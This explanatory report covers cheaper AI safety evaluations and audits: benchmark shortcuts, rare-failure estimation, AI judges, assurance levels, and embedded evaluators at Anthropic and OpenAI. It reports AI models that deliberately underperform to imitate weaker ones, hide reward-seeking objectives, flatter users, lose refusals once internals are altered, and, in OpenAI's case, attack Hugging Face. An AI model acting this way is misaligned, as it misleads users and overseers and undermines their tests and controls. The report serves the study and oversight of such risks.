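That same month OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, its usual report on a model's safety tests, saying that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. Two days later it released o3, a stronger reasoning model, with a system card. When Anthropic tested both that summer, GPT-4.1 was more willing than o3 to help with simulated misuse. The models' ranking by ability did not predict how they would respond to harmful requests, though OpenAI may have been right that GPT-4.1 could not do anything dangerously new.

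### Whether similar scores mean similar behaviour

Benchmark scores are a reasonable guide to what a model can do. In a 2024 paper on "safetywashing", Richard Ren, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues compared dozens of language models and found that knowledge useful for making weapons correlated closely with general ability. A model that scores clearly below its reference on both is therefore unlikely to know much more about pathogens.

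The inference is less secure when the scores are close. Suppose a cyberattack takes 50 steps and a single mistake makes it fail. A model that gets each step right 98% of the time completes the attack in 36% of attempts, while one that gets each step right 99% of the time completes it in 61%. The second model scores only one point higher on a benchmark of single steps, so a developer could easily dismiss the difference as minor.

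A small benchmark might not reveal even a large difference. If two models each get about 60% of 200 questions right, the true gap between them could still be almost ten points in either direction, or somewhat less if they tend to miss the same questions. In its text, the European Commission tells developers to allow for measurement error with a sufficiently wide margin. One way is to require the new model to score lower than the reference by more than the margin of error, instead of accepting a tie.

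Scores are much weaker evidence of which requests a model will carry out. Andy Arditi and colleagues demonstrated this in 2024 with 13 open chat models. They found a pattern in each model's internal activity that accompanied refusals, and altered the model so that it could no longer produce the pattern. The altered models answered many harmful requests that the originals had refused, but their scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics hardly changed. By those scores, each altered model would look equivalent to its original. The EU's conditions should catch such a case, because the developer would know that it had removed a safeguard, but they are less likely to catch an unintended change.

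OpenAI made an unintended change of this kind in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then the model most ChatGPT users had. The update did well in automated evaluations and a small user trial. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, and it released the update anyway. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw it within days, and later said it would block a launch over such concerns even if the model's test scores were good.

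## Fewer and cheaper tests of AI models

A developer that tests every new model can still save money by running fewer or cheaper tests. A regulator who wants to allow this has to decide how much testing is enough. EU law offers a starting point in the principle of proportionality, under which anything the EU requires of a firm must be suitable, necessary and balanced. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, 2026) applies this principle to the tests that the AI Act requires for the most advanced models. The article grew out of workshops that the Commission's AI Office convened. Several of its authors work there but write in a personal capacity.

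### Suitable, necessary and balanced

A suitable test gives the regulator useful information about a particular risk. It should resemble real conditions, measure abilities that matter for the harm, and follow good measurement practice. It should also detect changes in a model's ability, which rules out tests that all models pass or all models fail.

A test is necessary in the legal sense if no other test is at least as informative and less burdensome. The burden includes the cost of developing and running the test, and any intrusion into the firm's business, such as access to sensitive parts of the model. For example, a regulator might have three tests of whether a model can help with cyberattacks. One costs €5,000 and catches 60% of dangerous models, another costs €8,000 and catches 50%, and a third costs €40,000 and catches 85%. The regulator can't justify the €8,000 test, because the €5,000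 one catches more for less money. The other two are necessary. On a graph of burden against effectiveness, they lie on the frontier, the line of tests that no test with a lower burden can match.

Balancing means choosing a point on the frontier between a test's cost and its miss rate. The regulator weighs the test's burden against the model's estimated risk, the certainty of that estimate, and the provider's size and capacity. A small provider might therefore get the €5,000 test, with a 40% miss rate, where a large one would get the €40,000 test, with a 15% miss rate.

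A lighter test can thus be lawful for two different reasons. One is necessity, where the lighter test is as informative as the test it replaces, so the regulator can fairly claim equal assurance. The other is balancing, where the regulator accepts less assurance to reduce the burden on the firm.

### Three tests of hacking ability

Mougan and colleagues illustrate the frontier with three published test suites that measure whether a model can find and exploit security flaws in open-source software.

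| | HonestCyberEval | BountyBench | CyberGym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Exploit planted flaws, with the relevant code pointed out | Carry out various stages of an attack, in conditions close to an expert's | Find and exploit a large and varied set of flaws from start to finish |
| Burden | Low, with a simple set-up | Higher, with several systems to set up and connect | Apparently the highest |
| Value of the result | Failure is informative, but success is only a weak sign of danger | Shows where in an attack the model fails | Most realistic, with the most cases |

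They conclude that each suite includes some tests on the frontier. A regulator might start with HonestCyberEval and require one of the others if it saw signs of higher risk. The comparison is qualitative, with no prices or miss rates, so it can't show how much detection a developer gives up by stopping at the cheapest suite.

No method yet exists for showing that two tests are "equally effective", and the article lists this as an open research problem. One test may reveal more about how an attack fails while another covers more kinds of flaw, so they can't be ranked by a single number. Where the evidence is unclear, somebody has to judge whether the remaining difference matters for the risk. A non-inferiority trial could show whether two tests are equally effective within a given margin, but it would need hundreds of models known to be dangerous, and no regulator has that many.

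### Screening first

Mougan and colleagues recommend testing in stages. Evaluators begin with a cheap test, such as multiple-choice questions, and move to longer, more realistic tasks only if the first results are inconclusive or worrying. They stop once they are confident enough in their estimate of the risk.

Suppose 1,000 models need an assessment and 100 of them are dangerous. A full test costs €50,000 and catches 95% of the dangerous models, with no false alarms. A screen costs €500, flags 80 of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 90 of the other 900.

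| | Full test for every model | Screen, then full test if flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Full tests | 1,000 | 170 |
| Total cost | €50 million | €9 million |
| Dangerous models caught | 95 | 76 |
| Dangerous models that pass | 5 | 24 |
| Chance that a passed model is dangerous | 0.6% | 2.6% |

Screening models first saves 82% of the cost of giving every model the full test, but it lets through nearly five times as many dangerous models. Improving the full test would hardly help, because the screen misses 20% of the dangerous models and those never get the full test.

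The screen therefore has to be more sensitive than the full test, even though it is cheaper. It can be if it raises many false alarms. If a more cautious screen flagged 99 of the dangerous models and half of the others, 549 models would go on to the full test. The process would then catch 94 dangerous models for about €28 million, which is almost equal detection for a little over half the price.

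Savings also depend on how many models have borderline results. Some methods stop testing as soon as the result is clear. They need little testing in clear cases but can need almost the full benchmark to tell two similar models apart, according to *Are We Testing Too Much?* (Ling, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 119 papers on more efficient benchmarks.

### When failing an easy task rules out danger

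The argument for cheap screening tests is that a model that can't do an easy version of a task won't manage the hard version. HonestCyberEval, for example, shows the model the code that contains the flaw. If the model can't exploit the flaw even then, it is unlikely to find and exploit one by itself in a large program.

This reasoning holds only if the testers helped the model do its best, which evaluators call elicitation. A capable model can fail because it refuses the request, lacks a tool that an attacker would give it, runs out of time, or deliberately does badly. A test with too few attempts can also miss a capability. A model that succeeds in 10% of attempts will fail a single-attempt test 90% of the time, but an attacker who can try 20 times has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once.

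Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured how repeating a harmful request affects the chance of getting a harmful answer. They put 313 such requests to several small open models and had an AI judge score the answers. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once, choosing the most likely word at each step, 1.6% of its answers were harmful. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74.0% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. Qwen2.5-7B had the same 1.6% on single answers but reached only 63.9% with repeated sampling, a difference that the single-answer test did not show. A popular model may well receive the same question 10,000 times, even if few people would ask it that often themselves.

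### Lighter-touch evaluations in the EU code

For a full assessment, the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* requires developers to use state-of-the-art methods to elicit what a model can do, including extra computation, better tools and fine-tuning. They must at least match the skill of the people who might misuse the model, and reduce the chance that the model deliberately underperforms.

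The code also requires "lighter-touch" evaluations, such as automated tests, throughout a model's life. The developer sets the trigger points, such as an amount of time or training compute, and uses the results to decide whether a deeper assessment is due. These evaluations "need not adhere to Appendix 3", which contains the elicitation rules. A developer can therefore give a partly trained model a quick test without tools or fine-tuning, see it fail the tasks, and continue without a deeper assessment.

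The damage is limited because the lighter tests supplement the full assessment, which the developer must still complete before releasing the model. Until then, the lighter tests may be the only evaluations the code requires, even if the developer's staff are already using the model. The exemption for models similar to an assessed one is stricter because its light benchmarks must follow the code's ordinary rules for evaluations, including those on elicitation.

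Small developers may put less detail in their report to the AI Office and may ask it for help arranging outside evaluations, but the elicitation standard for testing their models is the same as for other developers.

### What evaluations cost to run

Testing a chatbot on multiple-choice questions is cheap. Testing an agent, a system that carries out a task over many steps with tools, costs far more because each task involves many calls to the model. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) reports costs from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project that spent roughly $40,000 running many agents on nine benchmarks. The project ran each combination of model and scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and memory, only once. A typical agent cost about $800 to test on eight of the benchmarks. The cost of a single coding task ranged from $0.08 to $32, depending mainly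 on the model and scaffold.

Later figures are similar. *EarlyEval* (2026) puts the cost of running a frontier model once through SWE-bench Verified, a popular set of coding tasks, at several hundred dollars. *DRBench Pro* (2026), a benchmark for agents that write research reports, has 144 cases and lists the costs for each agent. *PiSAs* (2026) tests whether AI systems that serve several users share each user's information only with people who should have it, and its costs include an AI judge to score the results.

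| Evaluation | Size | Fees for using the models |
|---|---|---|
| Coding (SWE-bench Verified), from Ndzomga | 50 tasks | Median $163, highest $1,600 |
| General assistance (GAIA), from Ndzomga | 165 tasks | Median $140, highest $2,829 |
| Customer service (TAU-bench Airline), from Ndzomga | 50 tasks | Median $22, highest $180 |
| Research reports, from *DRBench Pro* | 144 reports | $30 for Qwen Deep Research, $307 for o3 Deep Research |
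| Handling of private information, from *PiSAs* | About 6,500 runs | $1,549 in total |

Even a firm with 40 employees could afford these sums, but they cover only small samples. Supporting a failure rate below 1% takes 299 trials without a failure, which would cost about $975 at Ndzomga's median price of $3.26 per coding task. Testing for a rate below 0.1% would cost about $9,800, and for a rate below 0.01%, about $98,000. At $32 per task, testing for a rate below 0.01% would cost nearly $1 million.

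The fees also exclude staff costs. Under the EU code, at least 20 working days is appropriate for most evaluations of a serious risk. If three specialists each cost €600 a day, their work costs €36,000, many times the fees for a typical agent on all eight benchmarks. Cutting the number of benchmark questions therefore saves little of the total cost of a one-off assessment. It saves much more for a developer that tests a new version every week with an automated system.

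### How a few questions can predict a full score

Many benchmarks contain far more questions than they need to produce a reliable average. Researchers shorten them with item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates a test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty together. In a common version, the chance that a model answers correctly is

*P* = 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−*a*(*θ* − *d*)</sup>)

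where *θ* is the model's ability, *d* is the question's difficulty, and *a* is its discrimination, meaning how sharply it separates weaker models from stronger ones. If a model's ability is one unit above the difficulty, it has a 73% chance of answering correctly when *a* is 1 and a 95% chance when *a* is 3.

To estimate these values, researchers need many earlier models' answers to the full benchmark. They can then choose a small set of questions, and a new model answers only those. *Zipbench* (2026), for example, describes each question by several numbers instead of a single difficulty score, groups similar questions and keeps one from each group.

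*Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) explains how a widely used formula turns those answers into a full score. The formula averages the model's real results on the questions it answered and its predicted results on all the others, weighted by the number of questions in each group. Suppose a model answers 100 of 3,000 questions and gets 70% right, and its estimated ability implies 66% on the other 2,900. Its estimated full score is then 66.1%, based almost entirely on predicted results.

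The formula comes from tinyBenchmarks, a 2024 project by Felipe Maia Polo and colleagues. They found that 100 well-chosen questions could estimate a model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge with about 14,000 questions, to within about two percentage points on average. Later results vary:

- *Every Wrong Answer Counts* (2026) also uses which wrong answer a model picks. About 40 multiple-choice questions were enough to place a new model among the others almost as well as the full method did.
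- *LLM Benchmark Compression via Maximum Independent Set Prompt Selection on Proximity Graphs* (2026) includes a test of item response theory on 66 models. The method needed 625 questions, 20.9% of the total, to get the average error down to two points. At least 91% of pairs of models then came out in the right order.
- *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) looked at the plain score on the chosen questions, without a correction for the missing ones. On a multilingual version of MMLU, one common selection method overstated the full score by about eight points on average.

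Choosing questions at random competes well with other ways of shortening a test. If a model gets half of about 3,000 questions right, a random sample of 625 will estimate its score with an average error of about 1.4 percentage points. *Laplace-PSN-IRT* (2026) found that random subsets, some with only 50 questions, could reproduce a full ranking well, but it calls this a fairly easy task because the same statistical model produced both rankings.

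Ling and colleagues conclude that no share of questions is always safe to remove. The selection relies on how earlier models answered, and different questions may be hard for a much more capable model, in which case the advantage over random selection may disappear. This is a problem for safety assessments because the models that most need testing differ most from their predecessors.

### Rankings are easier to preserve than scores

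Agents complicate testing further because the same model can do much better or worse with a different scaffold. On eight agent benchmarks, Ndzomga kept only the tasks that 30–70% of earlier agents had solved. This removed 44–70% of the tasks and preserved the rankings well. Even when the tested agents used a scaffold that was not used to choose the tasks, the best selection method put about 90% of pairs of agents in the right order.

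Predictions of the actual scores were much less reliable. They explained 90% of the variation between agents in the easiest setting but only 65% with an unfamiliar scaffold. On one web-browsing benchmark, they were worse than guessing the average score for every agent. The rule also needs enough tasks of medium difficulty, and one science benchmark had only four such tasks.

A customer choosing between products may need only a ranking, but a safety rule usually compares a score with a fixed limit. Suppose a developer must add safeguards once a model completes 50% of a set of hacking tasks. A short test that scores the model at 40% when its true score is 55% would lead to the wrong decision, even if the test correctly ranked the model second in hacking ability among those on the market.

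The choice of tasks matters as well as their number. *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?* (2026) warns that a partial run can save money while covering the wrong groups of tasks. If a test of a customer service agent stops after the refund requests, it may measure the success rate for refunds accurately but not show whether the agent cancels the wrong person's flight.

### Why a good average can hide rare failures

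Suppose a safety benchmark has 10,000 prompts and a model gives a dangerous answer to ten of them, for a score of 99.9%. A random sample of 200 prompts has an 82% chance of including none of those ten, in which case the model scores 100%. The short test then misses every dangerous answer, even though its score differs from the full score by only a tenth of a percentage point, which is excellent by the usual standard for shortened benchmarks.

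Choosing questions by how well they separate models can make this worse. A question that nearly every earlier model answered safely gives almost no information about which model is better, so this method tends to drop it. Ndzomga's rule would remove any task that more than 70% of agents handled correctly. That is sensible for a ranking, but a task that 99% of agents handle correctly may be the only one that reveals a rare and serious fault.

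Stopping a test run early has a similar drawback, because it can miss harmful actions that come later. *EarlyEval* describes a program that predicts whether an agent will complete its task and ends the run once confidence in the prediction is high enough. On three benchmarks, this saved many steps while keeping success rates and rankings close to those from full runs. But if a run ended at step 25, the test would miss an agent deleting a customer's files at step 40.

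### Aiming tests at likely failures

Testers can find rare failures with fewer tests by using importance sampling, which concentrates on the inputs most likely to cause failures and then corrects for how often those inputs occur in real use. Suppose 1% of real requests contain a date format that a model sometimes misreads, and the model fails on 20% of those. A random sample of 1,000 requests would include about ten with this format and produce about two failures. If the testers instead draw 500 requests with the format, they will see about 100 failures. Multiplying that 20% failure rate by the format's 1% share of real requests gives an overall rate of 0.2%, with far less random error than the random sample.

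Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, measured very low error rates on school mathematics problems. With random testing, it would take about ten million trials to estimate a failure rate of one in 100,000 to within about a tenth of its value. But the failures were concentrated on certain values in the problems. On a juggling problem, for example, one model made 82% of its mistakes when a particular fraction was 2/7. The researchers wrote a program that learned which values led to more failures and tested those more often. In the best case, it needed 156 times fewer trials than random testing for the same precision.

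The method showed that models with accuracy above 99.9% could still differ in their failure rates, in one case by a factor of 2.4. However, it works only where testers can describe the inputs as a template with blanks to fill in. It also needs some failures to learn from, so Kim and colleagues left out combinations of model and problem for which they saw too few.

Angell and colleagues applied the same idea to a model's answers. They altered each model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, sampled answers from the altered model, and corrected for how much less likely the original model was to give each one. They matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. The method needs access to the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so an outside assessor could not use it on a closed model without the developer's help.

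They also found that rewording a request, with no attempt to trick the model, could change the chance of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For one request about spreading xenophobia, the chance that the model Phi-4 would comply rose from about one in a million to 19%. A cheap and precise estimate for a single prompt can therefore be badly wrong about the harm people could get from the model.

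*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that doesn't need access to a model's weights. It finds the prompts that produce the most extreme answers, generates variations on them and repeats. If each of four rounds keeps the most extreme tenth, the last group represents one prompt in 10,000. With as few as 200 trials, the researchers could estimate how often a model produces extremely long answers. They used artificial prompts whose probabilities they could calculate, and they warn that the results do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

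### Forecasting failures nobody has seen yet

Another approach is to extrapolate. A prompt that gets a harmless answer once can still produce a harmful one if it is run again. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates the chance of a harmful answer for each test prompt, then uses the ten highest values to forecast the highest value among many more prompts.

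Suppose a developer tests 1,000 prompts. The tenth-worst has a 1 in 10<sup>6</sup> chance of producing a harmful answer, and the worst has a 1 in 10<sup>5</sup> chance. The exponent therefore falls by one-sixth, from 6 to 5, between the worst 1% of prompts and the worst 0.1%. The method assumes that it falls by the same proportion with each further tenfold increase in prompts. Among 100,000 prompts, the exponent would be about 3.5, so the worst prompt would have roughly a 1 in 3,000 chance of producing a harmful answer.

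Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, checked such forecasts against real results for requests about dangerous chemicals and biological agents. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to predict the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. Some misses were very large, and the average error was about a factor of 50. In a smaller experiment, in which the researchers sampled complete answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the average error was about a factor of 1.5.

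A forecast that could be wrong by a factor of ten is useful as a warning. If it puts the risk at 1 in 3,000 and the developer's limit is 1 in a million, the developer should not release the model, because the risk would exceed the limit even if the forecast were ten times too high. But such a forecast only weakly supports a claim that the risk is just below the limit. The researchers also drew the test prompts and the later prompts from the same source, whereas real attackers change their methods when the first ones fail.

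A developer with many users can test a new model before release by using it to replay their past conversations, as OpenAI did for GPT-5.4. Using this method, Williams and colleagues correctly predicted the direction of change 92% of the time for kinds of misbehaviour that became at least 1.5 times more or less common after release. For smaller changes, the method was often no better than assuming the new model would behave like the old one. They also found that it gave better estimates than a set of deliberately difficult prompts for six of nine kinds of forbidden content. The method becomes imprecise for very rare events, because even a large sample of conversations contains few of them.

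OpenAI explains on its alignment blog that real conversations are private, so outside evaluators generally can't use this method. A new developer has no past conversations to replay. This cheap and fairly realistic test is therefore available mainly to the largest firms, which have the least need for a lighter track.

### AI judges

A person or an AI model also has to judge whether each answer was harmful or correct. If a person spent five minutes on each of the 6,500 runs in *PiSAs*, judging them would take about 540 hours and cost more than €20,000 at €40 an hour. The runs and the AI judges together cost $1,549. The judges needed 5.6 times as many model calls as the runs but did not account for most of the cost.

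AI judges have been about as consistent as people on ordinary questions since at least 2023. That year, Lianmin Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 and human experts choose the better of two chatbot answers. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with the experts 85% of the time, and the experts agreed with one another 81% of the time. But Ling and colleagues warn that good overall accuracy can hide errors on particular kinds of cases. Angell and colleagues add that a sufficiently capable model could do harm in ways that a judge fails to notice.

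An assessor can correct an automated judge's errors by having people check a random sample of its decisions. Suppose the judge marks 6% of 10,000 answers as harmful. People then review a random 500 and find that the judge missed 12 harmful answers and wrongly marked two harmless ones. The judge therefore undercounted by ten in 500, or two percentage points, so the corrected rate is 8%. This estimate is about as precise as one from 1,200 human reviews without a judge, so using the judge saves more than half of the human work without adding bias.

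Some evaluators instead use a cheap judge for the easy cases and send only the doubtful ones to a person or a stronger model. As with any other screen, a harmful answer that the judge confidently marks as safe gets no further review. A random check can find such errors if they are common. But if the judge misses a kind of harm that occurs in one answer in 10,000, a random sample of 500 answers has only a 5% chance of containing an example.

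## Giving auditors less time and less access

A developer can keep an outside auditor and still save money by giving the auditor less time and less access. Suppose two auditors check the same claim, that an AI company obeyed its own rule for releasing models. One has three weeks and a folder of documents, while the other has three months, the test logs and permission to question staff. Financial auditing has names for two such levels of work, and the auditor's report has to make clear which one was done.

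### Reasonable and limited assurance

ISAE 3000, the international standard for assurance on matters other than past accounts, defines reasonable and limited assurance by the risk that the auditor reaches a wrong conclusion. For reasonable assurance, the auditor must reduce this risk to an acceptably low level. For limited assurance, the auditor may leave a larger risk, as long as the work still raises readers' confidence by clearly more than a trivial amount. The standard sets no percentage for either level, so two auditors can give limited assurance after quite different amounts of work.

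Company accounts can be checked at the same two levels, through an audit or a review. Suppose a furniture company reports €2 million of stock. In an audit, the auditor would normally attend the stock count and compare a sample of items with the purchase invoices. In a review, the accountant mainly asks questions and compares figures, and would look further if something seemed wrong, such as stock doubling while sales stayed the same. If the managers have invented a tenth of the stock and the total looks normal, the review will probably miss it, but an auditor who attends the count may notice that goods are missing.

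The conclusions are also worded differently. An auditor states that the accounts "present fairly" the company's position, while an accountant who carries out a review states that "nothing has come to our attention" to suggest that they don't. The second statement can be true even if the accountant checked very little. If 1% of a company's invoices are false, someone who checks 10 at random has about a 90% chance of finding nothing wrong. ISAE 3000 therefore requires a limited assurance report to summarise the work done and state that the assurance is substantially lower than reasonable assurance.

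Lawmakers sometimes choose the lower level of assurance on purpose. The EU requires only limited assurance on the sustainability reports of its largest companies, although their accounts need a full audit. Limited assurance is not intended to match a full audit, unlike the simplified standard for less complex entities, which is intended to give reasonable assurance under a shorter set of rules.

### Four levels for AI developers

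*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar scale of AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for the companies that build the most advanced AI models.

| | AAL-1: limited | AAL-2: moderate | AAL-3: high | AAL-4: very high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | A few weeks to a few months | Months at least | Several years | Continuous |
| Access | Several versions of the model, through an interface; a few internal documents; key staff | Some model internals; samples of training logs; decision records; staff from several departments | All models' internals; training data; any process, decision or relevant employee | As for AAL-3, plus computing hardware and short-notice visits |
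| Can detect | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in the documents | Carelessness; rules that staff ignore; cherry-picked test results | Most concealment; large secret training runs | Deliberate deception, including fairly small secret training runs |
| Cannot detect | Abilities that take skill to draw out; rules that staff ignore; deliberate concealment | Problems outside the sample; secret systems; sophisticated fraud | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Entirely new methods of evasion |
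| Readiness, as estimated in January 2026 | Possible already | Early to mid-2026 | Perhaps early 2027 | Perhaps late 2027 |
| Rough cost | $300,000–600,000 | $1 million or more | Several million dollars a year | Several million dollars a year |

The costs are loose guesses, and the dates for the two highest levels assumed that large investments would begin soon.

At AAL-1, auditors run their own private tests for dangerous abilities, attack the model a limited number of times, read the documents they receive, and ask key staff who reports to whom. They largely accept the company's statements without checking them. At AAL-2, they rely mainly on evidence they have gathered themselves. They repeat a sample of the company's tests, attack the model at length, and look for signs that it deliberately underperforms. They also compare a statistical signature of the model they tested with that of the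 model on sale, which would expose a developer that showed auditors one product and sold another, as PIP did with its breast implants.

AAL-3 auditors stay for years and watch major training runs and release decisions as they happen. At AAL-4, auditors assume that the developer may be cheating and has ample resources to do it. Several independently selected teams inspect buildings at short notice, take apart samples of chips to look for tampering, and offer bounties to whistleblowers. Brundage and colleagues intend AAL-4 for uses such as checking an AI safety agreement between the United States and China.

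The rules on independence also tighten at higher levels. At AAL-1, auditors only have to meet ordinary standards for disclosing conflicts of interest. From AAL-3 up, someone other than the audited company must pay for the audit. In Gujarat, pollution auditors reported far more honestly after researchers changed their incentives, including who paid them, so there is a case for separate funding at the lower levels too.

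Time and access matter because an audit can accurately describe what it examined and still give a wrong picture of the company. For example, an auditor may correctly find that a public chatbot is well protected but not know that the developer's engineers use a version without the safeguards. The chatbot itself can also change after the audit if the developer gives it a new tool or loosens a filter. Only audits at the higher levels examine enough of the company to rule out most of these errors.

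### One claim at two levels

Suppose a developer's policy forbids releasing a model until its safety team has approved the results of a set of hacking tests. The developer claims it followed this rule for its latest model.

An AAL-1 auditor receives the policy, an organisation chart and a signed statement that the company followed the rule. The auditor asks the head of safety how approvals work and tests the model's hacking ability through an interface. This could reveal that the policy names a committee that no longer exists, or that the model easily completes attacks the company said it couldn't. But if the head of safety approved the results two days after the release, none of the documents would show it. The auditor can conclude only that the rule exists, that the company says it was followed, and that three weeks of work found no evidence to the contrary.

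An AAL-2 auditor also receives the release checklist, the approval record and the log of disputes that staff referred to senior managers. The auditor can now see from the approval's date that it came late. Repeating some of the hacking tests may show that the company ran them on an earlier version of the model. Interviews with engineers may reveal that they had already scheduled the launch and regarded the approval as a formality. If everything is in order, the auditor can state that the audit "confirmed the release gate was followed for this deployment", to use Brundage and colleagues' example.

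An auditor's conclusion covers only the releases examined. If a company made 40 releases in a year and broke a rule in two of them, an auditor who examines ten at random has only a 44% chance of picking at least one of the two. An AAL-2 auditor also assumes that nobody has forged the records.

### A scale that does not claim equivalence

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced of them. They never suggest that the two are equivalent. Auditors report lower confidence after the cheaper audit, and Brundage and colleagues consider this acceptable where an error would do less harm.

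Suppose that one release in ten is unsafe, an unsafe release causes a loss of $100 million, and AAL-2 catches 20 more of every 100 unsafe releases than AAL-1. The deeper audit then avoids an expected loss of $2 million per release and costs perhaps $700,000 more. If the loss were $10 million, AAL-2 would avoid only $200,000, and AAL-1 would be the sensible choice.

The levels mostly describe the auditor's work and don't account for how likely a problem was before the audit. A pass at AAL-1 could therefore justify as much trust as a pass at AAL-2 if the developer audited at AAL-1 had safer models to begin with, but the AAL on the report is no evidence that it did.

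### Experiments on what access reveals

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Stephen Casper and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors who can only send questions to a model and read its answers miss too much. They can't use the model's internal activity to find stronger attacks, or retrain the model to see whether it has hidden abilities. At the time, there was little direct evidence of how much this limited access affects an audit.

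In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic compared audits with different access in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to give whatever answers it believed the programs scoring it would rate highly, even silly ones, such as recipes with chocolate added regardless of the dish. Four teams who did not know this then looked for what was wrong with the model. The three teams with access to its internals and training data found the hidden objective, while the fourth, which could only question the model, did not. But this is a very small sample. If access made no difference and one team was bound to fail, there was a one-in-four chance that it would be the team with the least access.

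Later results are less clear-cut. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Jordan Taylor and colleagues had one team prepare five models, some of which deliberately underperformed on tests, and another team try to identify the underperformers. Questioning the models didn't work, because the underperformers convincingly imitated weaker models. Training the models on correct answers brought out the hidden ability, but it also improved some honest models, so the investigators couldn't reliably tell the two groups apart. *AuditBench* (2026), by Abhay Sheshadri and colleagues, contains 56 models with planted hidden behaviours and an AI agent that investigates them. The agent did best with tools that only questioned the model. Tools for examining the model's internals sometimes helped, but several that worked well on their own did not help the agent.

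Access to a model's internals is only as useful as the auditor's methods for interpreting them, and those methods are still immature. Training data and company records are easier to interpret because a person can read them. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) tried out a procedure that uses staff interviews and records. They applied it to two ordinary systems, a company's document-tagging tool and a public agency's tool for allocating housing aid. They found problems specific to each system, but didn't test how many an auditor would have found without the interviews.

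### What METR found inside Anthropic

The most informative real case concerns one sentence in Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026. It stated that AI had sped up the company's research considerably, but by less than a factor of two, which was the early-warning threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two, and the company called it "plausible" that the true figure was higher. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, also read the private version and calculated from its figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

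In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from then-current models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Access to the private report changed the answer to a question that a safety rule depended on. The revealing figures came from one document, which an auditor could have read in a day.

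METR spent far longer, working for 11 weeks with internal test scores, computing and staffing data, and about 15 interviews, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). Most of the team concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before October 2025. They were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. Outsiders could hardly have established this without the internal data. However, METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models. *METR의 Anthropic 내부 AI R&D 가속 평가* (2026), a summary on a Korean programming forum, adds that partway through the assessment, Anthropic withdrew a previously agreed check of how it allocated its compute.

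Another part of the same risk report, on misaligned AI behaviour, got a much lighter review. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR worked only from Anthropic's internal version. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but did not, and it redacted nothing. The researchers call their review "relatively lightweight" and state these conditions at the top, so readers can give the result less weight.

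Some of an auditor's confidence comes from outside the audit. In March 2026, METR reviewed an unredacted report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage people's work (METR, 2026). METR noted some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's own alignment assessment had missed. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low, but would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. An auditor who examines a model before its release does not have that evidence.

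### Evaluators inside the companies

Until recently, outside evaluators usually tested a finished model shortly before its release. In September 2026, Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* argued that this is too late. Some of the worst risks arise while a company is using a model internally, and many depend on the company's monitoring and procedures as much as on the model. Apollo, which tests models for deception, gave the example of an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. The problem arose much earlier in development, so a test of the final version could not have caught it.

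The two companies have since let evaluators work on their premises. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people received company equipment and workspace. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. It also works with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture.

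OpenAI followed in November with four assessors, each with a narrower task:

- Apollo is investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on them. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) gives it six people and four months.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and error. It sets its own priorities within that run.
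- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, is checking how well OpenAI's own alignment tests detect behaviour such as deception.
- Goodfire, a company that studies models' internals, will help monitor and debug training. Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but thinks Goodfire's role looks like contract work. He also notes that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged employee-level access in September, and that these terms fall short of that pledge.

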